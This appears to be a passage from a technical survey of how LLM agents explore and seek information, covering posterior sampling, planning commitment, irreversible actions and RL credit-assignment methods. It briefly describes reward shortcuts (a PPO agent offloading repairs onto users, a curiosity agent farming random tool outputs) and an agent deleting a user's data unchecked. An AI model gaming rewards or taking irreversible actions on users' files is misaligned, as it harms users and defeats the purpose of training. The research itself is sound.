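In posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis from its belief at the start of each episode, works out the best policy for that hypothesis, and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates its belief and draws again, without searching over future beliefs. The agent occasionally tries unlikely hypotheses, but stops drawing them as evidence against them accumulates. For many kinds of repeated task, researchers have proved limits on how much reward the agent loses while it learns.

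With the 16 doors, the agent draws a door at random and opens it. If the prize isn't there, it rules that door out and draws another. It never reads the map, because whichever door it assumes has the prize, the best action is to open that door. It takes 8.5 turns on average, while the Bayes-optimal agent takes two. With only three doors, both would average two turns, so the loss grows with the number of hypotheses that one observation could have distinguished. Liu and colleagues give a similar example of a mail robot that tries one office after another and never visits the building directory.

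Posterior sampling also does badly when the agent has only one attempt. In the bug example, it fixes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so it succeeds with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. An agent that always fixed A would succeed with probability 0.8. Trying B can give the agent information, but the agent has no second attempt in which to use it.

### Information-directed sampling

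Russo and Van Roy designed information-directed sampling partly to correct this fault. On each turn, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected regret, meaning the reward the agent expects to miss this turn by not knowing the best action. The denominator $g$ is the expected information gain about which action is best.

Suppose finding the prize earns 1. Opening one of the 16 doors has an expected regret of 15/16 and gains 0.34 bits, so its ratio of squared regret to information gain is 2.6. Reading the map has a regret of 1, because the agent can't find the prize that turn, but it gains all 4 bits, so its ratio is 0.25. The agent chooses the action with the lower ratio, so it reads the map.

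Because $g$ measures only information about the best action, learning irrelevant facts does not increase it. Even a weak test of which action is best does increase it, so the rule lets the agent gather evidence that is useful only in combination. In simulations of standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than posterior sampling.

Information-directed sampling still doesn't plan ahead. Russo and Van Roy describe it as a single-period problem that stands in for an intractable multi-period one, and they intended it for long runs. The ratio doesn't depend on how many turns remain, so the agent would still read the map on its last turn, even though opening any door would give it a 1-in-16 chance of winning.

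### Posterior sampling with language models

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built posterior sampling from three language-model roles. The first takes a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty, and writes one plausible version of the environment. The second chooses actions as if that version were true. After the episode, the third revises the summary. None of the prompts includes an instruction to explore. GPT-4o filled all three roles by default.

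One option in a five-option bandit paid off 60% of the time, and the others paid off 40% of the time. Over 100 tries, the language-model version had lower regret than a conventional posterior-sampling program, but only when the first model, which wrote the samples, ran at a temperature of 1.2. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 1 or below, the model often wrote a "sample" that favored whichever option had the most successes so far, and the agent stopped exploring. The comparison used only 20 runs of the language-model version.

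The method did best in word and number puzzles, where an ordinary posterior-sampling program would be hard to apply. In one, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits and learned after each attempt which digits were right. In the other, Wordle, it had six attempts to find a five-letter word. It beat three other agent designs in both puzzles, including Reflexion, which has a model write advice to itself after each failure. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved every agent in Wordle, but the best of the other designs with DeepSeek-R1 was not significantly better than posterior sampling with GPT-4o.

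In a customer-service task, the method's performance depended heavily on its list of hypotheses. GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and sometimes left out the true one. The agent then did about as well as its rivals, but it did far better than them when Arumugam and Griffiths made sure that the list included the true cause.

#### Random transitions

The method had more trouble when actions had random results. In RiverSwim, the agent starts at the downstream end of a river. Swimming upstream moves it forward only 35% of the time and sometimes pushes it back. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the upstream end and 0.005 for staying at the start, so it has to keep trying through many failures to discover the larger reward.

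With three positions in the river, GPT-4o's regret grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes, so it was learning very little. It misread probabilities in the sampled version and sometimes dropped a transition from the summary. Replacing GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-mini reduced regret to the level of the conventional program. The same replacement barely changed Reflexion's performance and made another competing method worse.

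With a fourth position and longer episodes, the improvement disappeared, and regret with o1-mini again grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Transitions that never happened remained possible in the summary for too long, and the sampled versions included rewards that didn't exist. Even when a sample was accurate, the second model often wrongly valued the small reward at the start above a long swim. Posterior sampling removes the need to plan over beliefs, but the agent still has to plan within the sampled environment. A conventional planner solves a four-position river instantly, so a designer could use one for this step. GPT-4o and o1-mini are old models, and current ones may handle longer rivers.

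#### Adding information gain

Arumugam and Griffiths also noticed the missing-map problem in Wordle. Once the agent knew three of the five letters, it kept them in every guess, because only such guesses could be the answer. So it could test only two new letters at a time, although a guess it knew was wrong could have tested five.

They built a version of information-directed sampling in which two more language models estimate each action's regret and information gain, and a program then minimizes the ratio. They tested it on a bandit with ten ordinary options, only one of which gave a reward, and an eleventh whose small reward revealed which one. In all ten runs, the agent chose the revealing option first and the rewarding one afterward. Posterior sampling never learned to do this. The new version also found the three-digit codes faster. These tests are small. The estimates also cover only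 the information from the next step, so the agent could still miss information that takes several steps to collect.

### Long plans or frequent replanning

Most language-model agents write a plan, carry out some of it, and revise it when something goes wrong, without using any of these methods. In October 2026, Huang, Cao and colleagues tested how much of a plan an agent should write before it observes its environment again (*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*).

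Their agents had to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing which rooms were connected. An aggressive agent guessed all the missing connections, planned the whole route and replanned only when a move failed. A conservative agent planned only as far as the connections it had seen. Some of the aggressive agents also received statistics about the buildings, such as "83% of the time, room 3 is to the west of room 8". The table shows averages per problem for agents that wrote their plans directly. These agents solved at least 99 of the 100 problems in every case.

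| Model | Measure | Aggressive | Aggressive with statistics | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | Failed attempts | 3.10 | 1.47 | 0.03 |
| | Model calls | 4.09 | 2.47 | 4.23 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Failed attempts | 2.69 | 1.51 | 0.09 |
| | Model calls | 3.68 | 2.51 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Failed attempts | 2.61 | 1.62 | 0.00 |
| | Model calls | 3.61 | 2.62 | 4.45 |

With the statistics, the aggressive DeepSeek-Flash agent made 1.76 fewer calls than the conservative one but had 1.44 more failures. Making long, aggressive plans is therefore worthwhile if avoiding a failure is worth less than about 1.2 calls, and the threshold is similar for the other two models. Without the statistics, the threshold falls to 0.3 calls or less. An agent that began aggressively and turned conservative after some failures had about one failure and made about three calls per problem when it had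 the statistics.

An aggressive plan resembles posterior sampling, since the agent fills in one version of the building and acts as if it were true, but the models mostly filled in the most likely version instead of sampling one. In a variant where the model described the building in a formal language for a conventional planner, it treated the statistics almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes added a likely connection back after observing that it wasn't there. Huang and colleagues calculated the statistics from the test buildings, so they were perfectly accurate. Inaccurate statistics could do more harm.

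The experiment did not test the agent that decision theory recommends, which would use the statistics to decide which way to explore and still replan after every room. The conservative agents never received the statistics, because Huang and colleagues counted any use of them as commitment. The recommended agent might have few failures and also need fewer calls.

### When mistakes cannot be undone

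In the coin game, an agent whose move fails needs one more attempt. Suppose instead that an agent needs disk space and finds a folder that is a disposable cache with probability 0.95 and the only copy of some data with probability 0.05. The reward is 1 for deleting a cache, −100 for deleting the data, and −0.1 for listing the folder's contents, which shows which it is.

| Agent | What it does | Expected reward |
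|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likeliest hypothesis | Deletes the folder | −4.05 |
| Posterior sampling | Deletes it 95% of the time | −3.85 |
| Bayes-optimal | Looks first, then deletes only a cache | 0.85 |

If every episode began with a fresh copy of the disk, the agent could make this mistake once, learn from it and do better in thousands of later episodes. The proofs for posterior sampling depend on such restarts or on some other way to recover. An agent working on a user's real files has neither, so its knowledge of the danger has to come from its prior.

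Posterior sampling has a second problem in a single long task, which has no episode boundaries at which to draw a new hypothesis. An agent that draws one at every step may set off toward one office, turn back toward another and reach neither. If it draws too rarely, it may keep acting on a hypothesis that its observations have already made unlikely.

Some planners add an explicit safety check. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a variant of BAMCP that ends a simulation early and gives it a value of zero once the task can no longer succeed. Hau and Abate also tested a check on a slippery grid, without a language model. If the learned model gave the chosen action too high a probability of an unsafe result, the agent took its second choice. Over 40 training episodes, average violations fell from 21.5 to 18.7, a difference about as large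 as the spread of the results. After the first ten episodes, there was no reduction. The agent had to learn which places were unsafe partly by entering them, which an agent that can't restart must avoid.

#### When looking is the mistake

Looking first is usually safe, because the agent can ignore what it sees. This holds only if the observation changes the agent's belief without changing its options. Opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. In the Bellman equation, such an observation changes the state $s$ as well as the belief $b$, and the loss from the change in $s$ can exceed the gain from the change in $b$.

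*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested in November 2026 whether models plan for the fact that observing something can rule out a later action. In 60 short stories, an agent could read records and then travel back in time to change an event, but it couldn't change anything it had read about. In one story, a dance troupe needs a dragon head, and there is a 30% chance that someone loaded it onto the troupe's van. The agent is certain to succeed if it goes back to load the head and also reads a notice that names the right gate. But if it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, there is a 70% chance that it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer load it. Looking at the photo therefore cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

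Half of the stories contained such a trap. The table shows how often each model read the trap record in those stories and how often it succeeded.

| Model | Read the trap | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |

When reading had no side effects, every model except GPT-4o-mini matched the optimal policy's 94%. The Claude models and GPT-6 Luna also understood the rule, but they worked out the consequence of reading only after they had read. Once a trap had closed, they almost always gave up the blocked change or attempted it while saying that it would fail.

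Reminders helped these three models. Adding one general sentence to the rules, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, cut their trap reads by between a third and a half. When Zhang attached the same sentence to every record, the rate of trap reads fell to 3% for Haiku 5.5, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet 5.5, and the models still read nearly all the records they needed. The sentence didn't identify the trap, so the models worked that out themselves once prompted to think ahead before each read. A harness could print a similar warning beside every tool call that might have a lasting effect, including calls that only read.

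## Training by reinforcement to seek information

Reinforcement learning does most of its computation before the agent is deployed, whereas tree search and other planners work out each action while the agent is running. The agent attempts many training tasks, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make actions from the better-scoring attempts more likely. Most systems use an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result.

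In theory, an outcome reward is enough to teach an agent to seek information. If the hidden variables of the training tasks come from a fixed prior and the agent sees its whole history, the policy with the highest average reward is the Bayes-optimal policy for that prior. This policy gathers information exactly when doing so increases its expected total reward. In practice, training often fails to find it.

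One obstacle is how training algorithms assign credit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, has the model attempt each task several times. It then gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on how far the attempt's total reward was above or below the group's average.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a red cylinder hidden under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so cups 2 and 4 are equally likely. An agent that guesses cup 4 is right half the time and then gets full credit, whereas one that first lifts cup 2 or 4 is always right, provided it understands what it sees. Over enough attempts, training should favor lifting. But when Sin and colleagues used the outcome reward to train three models that read images as well as text, the models performed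 worse on average than before training.

### Greedy agents

Even when a reward follows every action, language models explore little. *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's 2024 Gemma2 models on bandit problems with 10 or 20 buttons and 50 presses. With 10 buttons and written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried only 40% of the buttons, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. After roughly ten presses, the models mostly stopped trying new buttons and stayed with the best one they had found.

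The smallest model also tended to choose the button that appeared most often in the log, even when that button gave low rewards. In tests with logs that repeated one button up to 100 times, it did so in 96% of cases, compared with 14% for the largest model.

Schmied and colleagues then measured separately whether a model could work out the right action and whether it took that action. They asked Gemma2 27B to apply the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each option by its average payoff plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the agent has tried it. The paper reports that the model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time, though the paper's breakdown adds up to 90%. In 64% of those correct cases, the model still pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried. It pressed the button its calculation favored in only about a quarter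 of them.

The model clearly erred when it ignored its own calculation, but trying few buttons isn't always a mistake. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the larger models tried at most 45% of the buttons and still lost less reward than UCB, which begins by trying every button once. Schmied and colleagues call this result an artifact of the short run. It also fits the theory, in which exploring is worth less when little time remains to use the results.

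Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning helped on bandits that the models had not seen in training. The 2-billion-parameter model at first tried fewer buttons than before fine-tuning, but after 30,000 updates it tried 12 percentage points more of them. When a log repeated a button at most ten times, fine-tuning reduced the model's tendency to choose the most frequent button from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained strong for longer repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 each time the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and reduced the loss further. Telling the agent every button's payoff at the start helped a lot, so the models could use information better than they could collect it.

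### Information self-locking

When the only reward comes at the end, a question earns credit only if the agent also uses the answer well. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* that this can trap an agent that is weak at both choosing questions and tracking beliefs.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose a hidden fact has two equally likely values. The agent asks a useful question with probability $q$ and interprets the answer correctly with probability $k$. Otherwise it guesses. Its chance of success is

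$$0.5+0.5\,qk$$

If the agent asks a tenth of the time and can interpret a tenth of the answers ($q = k = 0.1$), it succeeds 50.5% of the time. If it learned to ask every time but still interpreted only a tenth of the answers, it would succeed 55% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,000 attempts at each rate of asking. Learning to interpret every answer while still asking only a tenth of the time would bring the same small gain. Success reaches 100% only if the agent both asks every time and interprets every answer.

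Zou and colleagues prove a more general result under several assumptions. While an agent is weak at both asking questions and tracking beliefs, one training update improves its questions at most in proportion to its skill at belief tracking. The informativeness of its questions and its existing skill limit how much the update improves belief tracking. An agent that starts out weak at both therefore needs many updates to get past this stage.

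The pattern appeared in MediQ, where an agent reads a short description of a patient, asks questions and then answers a multiple-choice medical question. Qwen2.5-7B's reward rose during training, but its questions did not become more informative. When a stronger belief tracker, such as a frontier model, received the replies to the same questions, the informativeness of the questions predicted success much better. The better questions had been useful, but the agent's poor belief updating had kept the training reward from reflecting their value.

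#### Replacing the answers with "Unknown"

To see how much an agent relies on the patient, Zou and colleagues replaced every reply with "Unknown" and left everything else the same.

| Agent | Accuracy with real replies | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points when the agent received real replies and by 25 points when it received no usable replies. The agent had mainly become better at answering from the opening description. It also kept its initial judgment more consistently, scoring 92.8 on a measure of this, up from 78.7.

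The test doesn't prove that the agent became worse at using answers, because a better first guess leaves fewer errors for the replies to correct. Before training, real replies removed about 15% of the errors that the agent made without them, and after training they removed 12%. Measured this way, the decline is much smaller than the halving in the table. A long run of "Unknown" replies may also have confused the untrained agent and lowered its accuracy somewhat.

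#### Moving credit within an attempt

Their remedy, AReW, marks individual decisions as good or bad. A question is good if the reply contains new evidence and bad if the user says, for example, "I cannot answer." A belief update is good if the agent's stated confidence in the true answer rises. If $A_t$ is the usual credit for decision $t$, AReW changes it to

$$A_t+\lambda u_t,\qquad u_t=\begin{cases}1/n_+&\text{if the decision is good}\\-1/n_-&\text{if it is bad}\\0&\text{if it has no mark}\end{cases}$$

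where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the good and bad decisions in that attempt, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The adjustments add up to zero, so AReW only moves credit from bad decisions to good ones. Suppose an attempt succeeds, each question has a credit of 0.3, and two of the four questions brought new evidence. With $\lambda=0.2$, the useful questions get 0.4 and the useless ones 0.2.

The table shows average rewards, as percentages, for Qwen2.5-7B trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard algorithm. In the preference tasks, the agent infers a user's tastes by asking the user to compare items on two or three attributes at a time. In the troubleshooting tasks, it diagnoses a fault that a user reports.

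| Task | Before training | PPO | AReW, questions only | AReW, questions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, two attributes | 15.0 | 24.0 | 46.0 | 49.3 |
| Preferences, three attributes | 10.0 | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| MediQ | 39.0 | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 24.3 | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 13.3 | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

AReW beat plain PPO in 27 of 28 comparisons across two models and seven tasks, so the direction of the effect is well supported, but the size of the largest gains is less certain. In the three-attribute task, randomly reversing 10% of the marks cut the score from 80.3 to 40.0, while reversing 20% cut it only to 65.0, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The marks carry no information when half of them are reversed, yet the agent still scored 30.3, against 18.3 for plain PPO.

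AReW also prevented a different shortcut in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a telecom company. A Qwen2.5-14B agent trained with PPO learned to have the user carry out repairs and used its own tools less and less. This solved some tasks but not those that required the agent's tools. Over 70 training steps, AReW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50.

### Weighting values by a belief over answers

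Zhang and colleagues change how the training algorithm assigns value, because ordinary training can reach its optimum by memorizing answers. They checked this by limiting a math model to 32 tokens per response. The model learned to skip its reasoning and state the answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems.

Their algorithm, BARL, treats each of several candidate answers as a hypothesis about which answer will be rewarded. For each math problem, the model writes five solutions, and the algorithm collects their answers $y_i$ along with the correct one. The value of a reasoning step $a_t$ after the text $s_t$ is then, up to rescaling,

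$$\sum_i Q_i(s_t,a_t)\;\pi(y_i\mid s_t)\prod_{t'<t}\exp\!\big(-\beta\,|r_{t'}-r_i(s_{t'},a_{t'})|\big)$$

Here $Q_i$ is the value of the step if $y_i$ were correct, and $\pi(y_i\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model would answer $y_i$ if it stopped now. The product lowers the weight of a hypothesis whenever its predicted reward $r_i$ differs from the observed reward $r$, and $\beta$ scales the reduction. The observed reward is the increase in the model's probability of the correct answer, so the algorithm can compute it only during training, when the correct answer is known.

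#### The four-answer tree

The theoretical argument for BARL is based on an example of a tree with four leaves, each a possible answer. Each answer is correct with probability 1/4, and reaching the correct one earns a reward of 1. A policy that depends only on its current position in the tree always goes to the same answer, so its expected reward is 1/4. An adaptive policy tries an answer, rules it out if it earns no reward, and backtracks to try another, so its expected reward is 1. In a tree with $2^{d-1}$ answers, the fixed policy's expected reward is $1/2^{d-1}$, and the adaptive policy's is still 1.

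The adaptive policy needs an average of 2.5 attempts when there are four possible answers and more than 500 when there are 1,024. Both its advantage and the number of attempts it needs grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. The tree problem has no penalty for extra attempts.

Backtracking also needs feedback after each attempt. In a math exam, nobody tells the model that its first answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is unavailable at test time and rely on the trained model to have learned it. An agent that goes through all four answers without feedback still has a 1/4 chance of choosing the right one. A model can often check its own work, for instance by putting a solution back into the equation. If such checks were correct 80% of the time, independently for each answer, an agent that picked at random from the answers that passed would be right about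 62% of the time. The benefit of backtracking in mathematics therefore depends on how well the model can check itself. A coding agent that can run tests is much closer to the situation in the tree.

The comparison with a memoryless policy also favors BARL. A reasoning model's context contains everything it has written so far, including the answers it has already tried. The rule "try the next answer on the list" would find the reward in the tree every time without using probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue in a footnote that the text still lacks the rewards. But if success ends the task, as it does in their toy experiment, a task that is still running means that every earlier attempt failed.

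In that experiment, a small network had to produce a digit three times in a row within 29 steps. The digit was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in testing. A single sequence of 29 digits can contain all 27 possible triplets, so a policy could pass the test without adapting. Ordinary training taught the network to produce 000 and 111, and it failed on 222. BARL instead rewarded each triplet that earlier attempts had not ruled out, even those that were never correct in training, so the network learned to keep trying new ones and passed.

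On real math problems, the gains were small.

| Model | GRPO | Progress reward | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4% | 59.6% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9% | 58.7% | 59.3% |

The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks. The method in the middle column uses the same progress signal as BARL without the weighting by belief, so the weighting added 0.6 or 0.7 points. BARL needed up to 39% fewer tokens than the progress method and up to 50% fewer than GRPO. How often a model backtracked had little to do with its accuracy.

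### Training across several attempts

An agent that will get another try at the same task can use the first one to learn. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026) describes LaMer, a method that trains agents to do this. The agent gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting state. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the prompt for the next attempt includes the earlier attempts and reflections. The model's weights stay fixed between attempts.

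LaMer credits an action for rewards in later attempts as well as its own:

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m>n}\gamma^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}$$

Here $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the total reward of a later attempt $m$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later attempts. LaMer uses $\gamma=0.6$ by default.

Suppose an agent has two attempts at a puzzle. If it tries for a quick win, it succeeds half the time on each attempt. If it explores first, it succeeds 40% of the time on the first attempt and 80% on the second. Training on single attempts favors the quick win, 0.5 to 0.4. With $\gamma=0.6$, the quick win is worth $0.5+0.5\times0.6\times0.5=0.65$ and exploring is worth $0.4+0.6\times0.6\times0.8\approx0.69$. If $\gamma$ were below about 0.43, the quick win would be worth more than exploring.

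The results for Qwen3-4B have the same pattern. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO that compares actions taken in the same state. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update.

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
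| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and the simulated online shop, LaMer scored 6 to 8 points lower than GiGPO on the first attempt but 14 to 19 points higher by the third. GiGPO's agents gained almost nothing from extra attempts because they tended to repeat what had failed. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agent sees the whole puzzle, so LaMer's gain there comes from correcting planning mistakes.

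When an agent can attempt a task only once, GiGPO would have been the better training method in two of the three environments. LaMer suits an agent that can restart, such as one that writes code in a disposable copy of a repository. An agent trained with LaMer could be dangerous on a user's real files, because it has learned to treat its first attempt as an experiment.

### Giving credit turn by turn

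If the designer has a program that computes the correct belief, the training algorithm can reward each question as soon as the answer arrives. *ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes tasks of this kind as Epistemic Decision Processes, a special case of existing models that use beliefs as states. In these tasks, a hidden variable stays fixed, each action produces an observation, and the reward for a turn depends on how the belief changes. A BAMDP mainly models uncertainty about the environment's rules, whereas in an Epistemic Decision Process the rules can be known and only the answer to the task is hidden.

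Their main test is a game in which the agent has ten turns to find a secret number, drawn from 1 to 100 in training. On each turn, it picks one of five clue-holders and asks about a property of the number, such as whether it is even. If $C_t$ is the set of numbers still possible, the main part of the reward is the share that the answer eliminates:

$$r_t=\frac{|C_t|-|C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

A question that splits the list in half always earns 0.5. A guess at one of 100 numbers earns 0.99 if right and 0.01 if wrong, for an average of about 0.02. ECHO plays several games in parallel and credits each question by comparing its reward with the rewards for the same turn in the other games.

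| Agent | Games solved | New questions that eliminated nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO | 14.7% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B with ECHO | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no training on the game | 43.1% | 25.4% |

The GRPO agent received the same rewards as the ECHO agent, including those for eliminating numbers, but GRPO added them up over the whole game and gave every question the same credit. The difference between 14.7% and 45.3% therefore comes from crediting each turn separately.

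The game's prompt lists the numbers that are still possible, so the agent doesn't have to track its own belief. This removes half of the locking problem that Zou and colleagues describe. The trained agent was far from ideal, since halving the list every turn would identify one of 100 numbers in at most seven questions. A program that knew the secret and always picked the most revealing question solved 86.2% of games.

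ECHO's credit is also myopic, because a question gets credit for what its own answer eliminates but none for making a later question possible. For example, an agent that had to walk down a corridor to reach a map would get no credit for the walk.

#### Learning when to stop

Sin and colleagues use the exact belief to teach an agent to recognize when it has seen enough to answer. During training, a reference policy looks ahead from that belief, and the agent's reward depends on how its action compares with the policy's choice. When the cylinder could be under either cup 2 or cup 4, lifting another cup scores about 0, while answering "cup 4" scores about −7, even if the cylinder is there.

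This method improved all three models on all three benchmarks, by 17.1% on average. The trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51%, 12% and 74% of episodes on the three benchmarks, compared with 8%, 0.4% and 36% before training. This increase came almost entirely from taking more steps. Each step added about as much evidence as it had before training, and the agents' written beliefs were not consistently more accurate.

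On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model itself listed several possible answers, the untrained models still committed to one 3–68% of the time, compared with 0.1–2.2% for the trained models. Like Gemma2 with the UCB rule, the untrained models already had information that should have changed their choice, and the training taught them to act on it.

#### Using the model's own belief

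Most real tasks have no program that can compute the correct belief. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the model's own probabilities. After each turn of Twenty Questions, they measure the probability $b_t$ that the model gives the true answer, and reward the turn by

$$\lambda\max\!\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\Big)$$

in addition to a reward for winning. If the model's beliefs are accurate, the average of the logarithm equals the expected information gain of the question, so the measure has a sound basis. Training raised success on new words from 10.0% to 24.8% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 33.7% for Qwen3-4B. With an outcome reward in place of the belief reward, the two models reached 16.5% and 24.4%.

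The rule that sets negative changes to zero creates a possible loophole. If the probability of the true answer goes from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1 and up to 0.2 again, the agent gets the same reward for each rise, although it has learned no more than it would have from one. Without the rule, the fall would cancel one of the rises. Auzina and colleagues nevertheless found that training was most stable with the rule in place.

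### When information itself earns the reward

Some training methods drop the task and reward an agent for curiosity instead, in the hope that what it learns will be useful later. The simplest version rewards the agent for surprising observations. A model predicts the next observation, and the lower the probability the model gave the actual observation, the higher the reward.

The weakness of this reward is known as the noisy-TV problem. A television that shows random static is always surprising and never informative, so a surprise-seeking agent can sit in front of it forever. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, make this exact. If $\rho$ is a predictor that gives correct Bayesian probabilities, the expected surprise at an observation $s_t$ after the history $h_t$ is

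$$\mathbb E\big[-\log\rho(s_t\mid h_t)\big]=I(s_t;\theta\mid h_t)+H(s_t\mid h_t,\theta)$$

The first term is the expected information gain about the hidden variables $\theta$. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew $\theta$. A coding agent with this reward might keep calling a tool that returns random identifiers, because each unpredictable output earns more reward.

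#### Measuring what an observation teaches

Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a predictor that learns in context could supply a better reward. They propose to measure how much an observation helps the predictor later:

$$r_t=\sum_{t'>t}\Big[\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'})-\log\rho(s_{t'}\mid h_{t'}\text{ with }s_t\text{ hidden})\Big]$$

Static on a television earns nothing by this measure, because seeing it doesn't improve any later prediction.

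In a general BAMDP, however, the measure can also reward an agent that has nothing left to learn. For example, an agent that knows exactly how slippery a floor is still earns a reward for seeing its current position, because that position helps predict the next one. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities equals the expected information gain in every BAMDP.

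The problem disappears when each result depends only on $\theta$ and the chosen action, as in a series of separate experiments. This condition holds in Twenty Questions but not for a coding agent, whose file edits can change later results. When it holds, the reward falls short of the information gain only by what the agent would have learned anyway from later observations, and this shortfall vanishes as the series gets longer.

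Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards on three tasks of the separate-experiment kind: estimating an unknown function, breaking a code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones in another game. Rewarding surprise worked well in both games when there was no noise. Each game also had a noisy version, in which one color or one type of stone produced random results. In the function task, some regions were much noisier than others. In all three noisy tasks, agents that sought surprise learned less than agents that acted at random. The new reward remained effective despite the noise, and on the function task it did as well as training directly for accurate predictions.

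The predictors were small networks trained for each task or, in some tests, exact Bayesian programs. A language model might do worse as the predictor. The proofs assume correct Bayesian predictions, and Elmoznino and colleagues point out that large models are often poorly calibrated and can violate the martingale property.

#### Information that nobody needs

Rewarding information gain can encourage the wrong behavior even when the gain is measured perfectly. If the reward is 0.1 per bit and the penalty is 0.02 per question, an agent gains net reward by asking about the irrelevant fifty-fifty fact in the bug example. Nath and colleagues warn that agents trained only with simulated partners might ask people too many questions.

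Auzina and colleagues got the best results when they set $\lambda$, the weight on the information reward, to 0.05 or 0.1, and training collapsed when they set it too high. The method of Sin and colleagues avoids having to choose a weight, because its reference policy values evidence only by how much it improves the chance of a correct answer, after allowing for the time it takes. But this requires a simulator that can provide the exact belief.

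## Teaching a model to imitate a Bayesian agent

A program that computes the correct belief for a training task can often do the whole task. It can choose the questions, update the belief and give the final answer in thousands of synthetic episodes. Fine-tuning then trains a language model to reproduce the records of these episodes. This is a form of distillation, with the program as teacher and the language model as student. It gives the model a target for every question, whereas under reinforcement learning a good question may earn no reward because the agent misread the reply.

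In November 2026, Li, Chang and Garcia tested the idea in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, using Llama-3.1-8B as the student and three tasks from the Multi-Turn Puzzles benchmark.

- In Circuit Decoding, three hidden logic circuits each take three input bits and return one bit. The agent knows how many gates of each kind they contain. It can test 18 of the 24 combinations of circuit and input, and must then state all 24 outputs.
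- In Movie Recommendation, a simulated user gives hidden weights to eight attributes of a film. The agent asks ten questions of the form "Would you prefer A or B?" about films the user has seen, then recommends one of 40 others.
- Word Guess is like Wordle with a list of 40 possible words and up to 40 attempts.

The teacher is a small program with no neural network. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates its belief by a variational method, which means that it searches a simple family $\mathcal Q$ of distributions for the best one:

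$$q_t=\arg\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\Big[\mathbb E_{q(\theta)}\log p(y_t\mid\theta,a_t)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,q_{t-1}\big)\Big]$$

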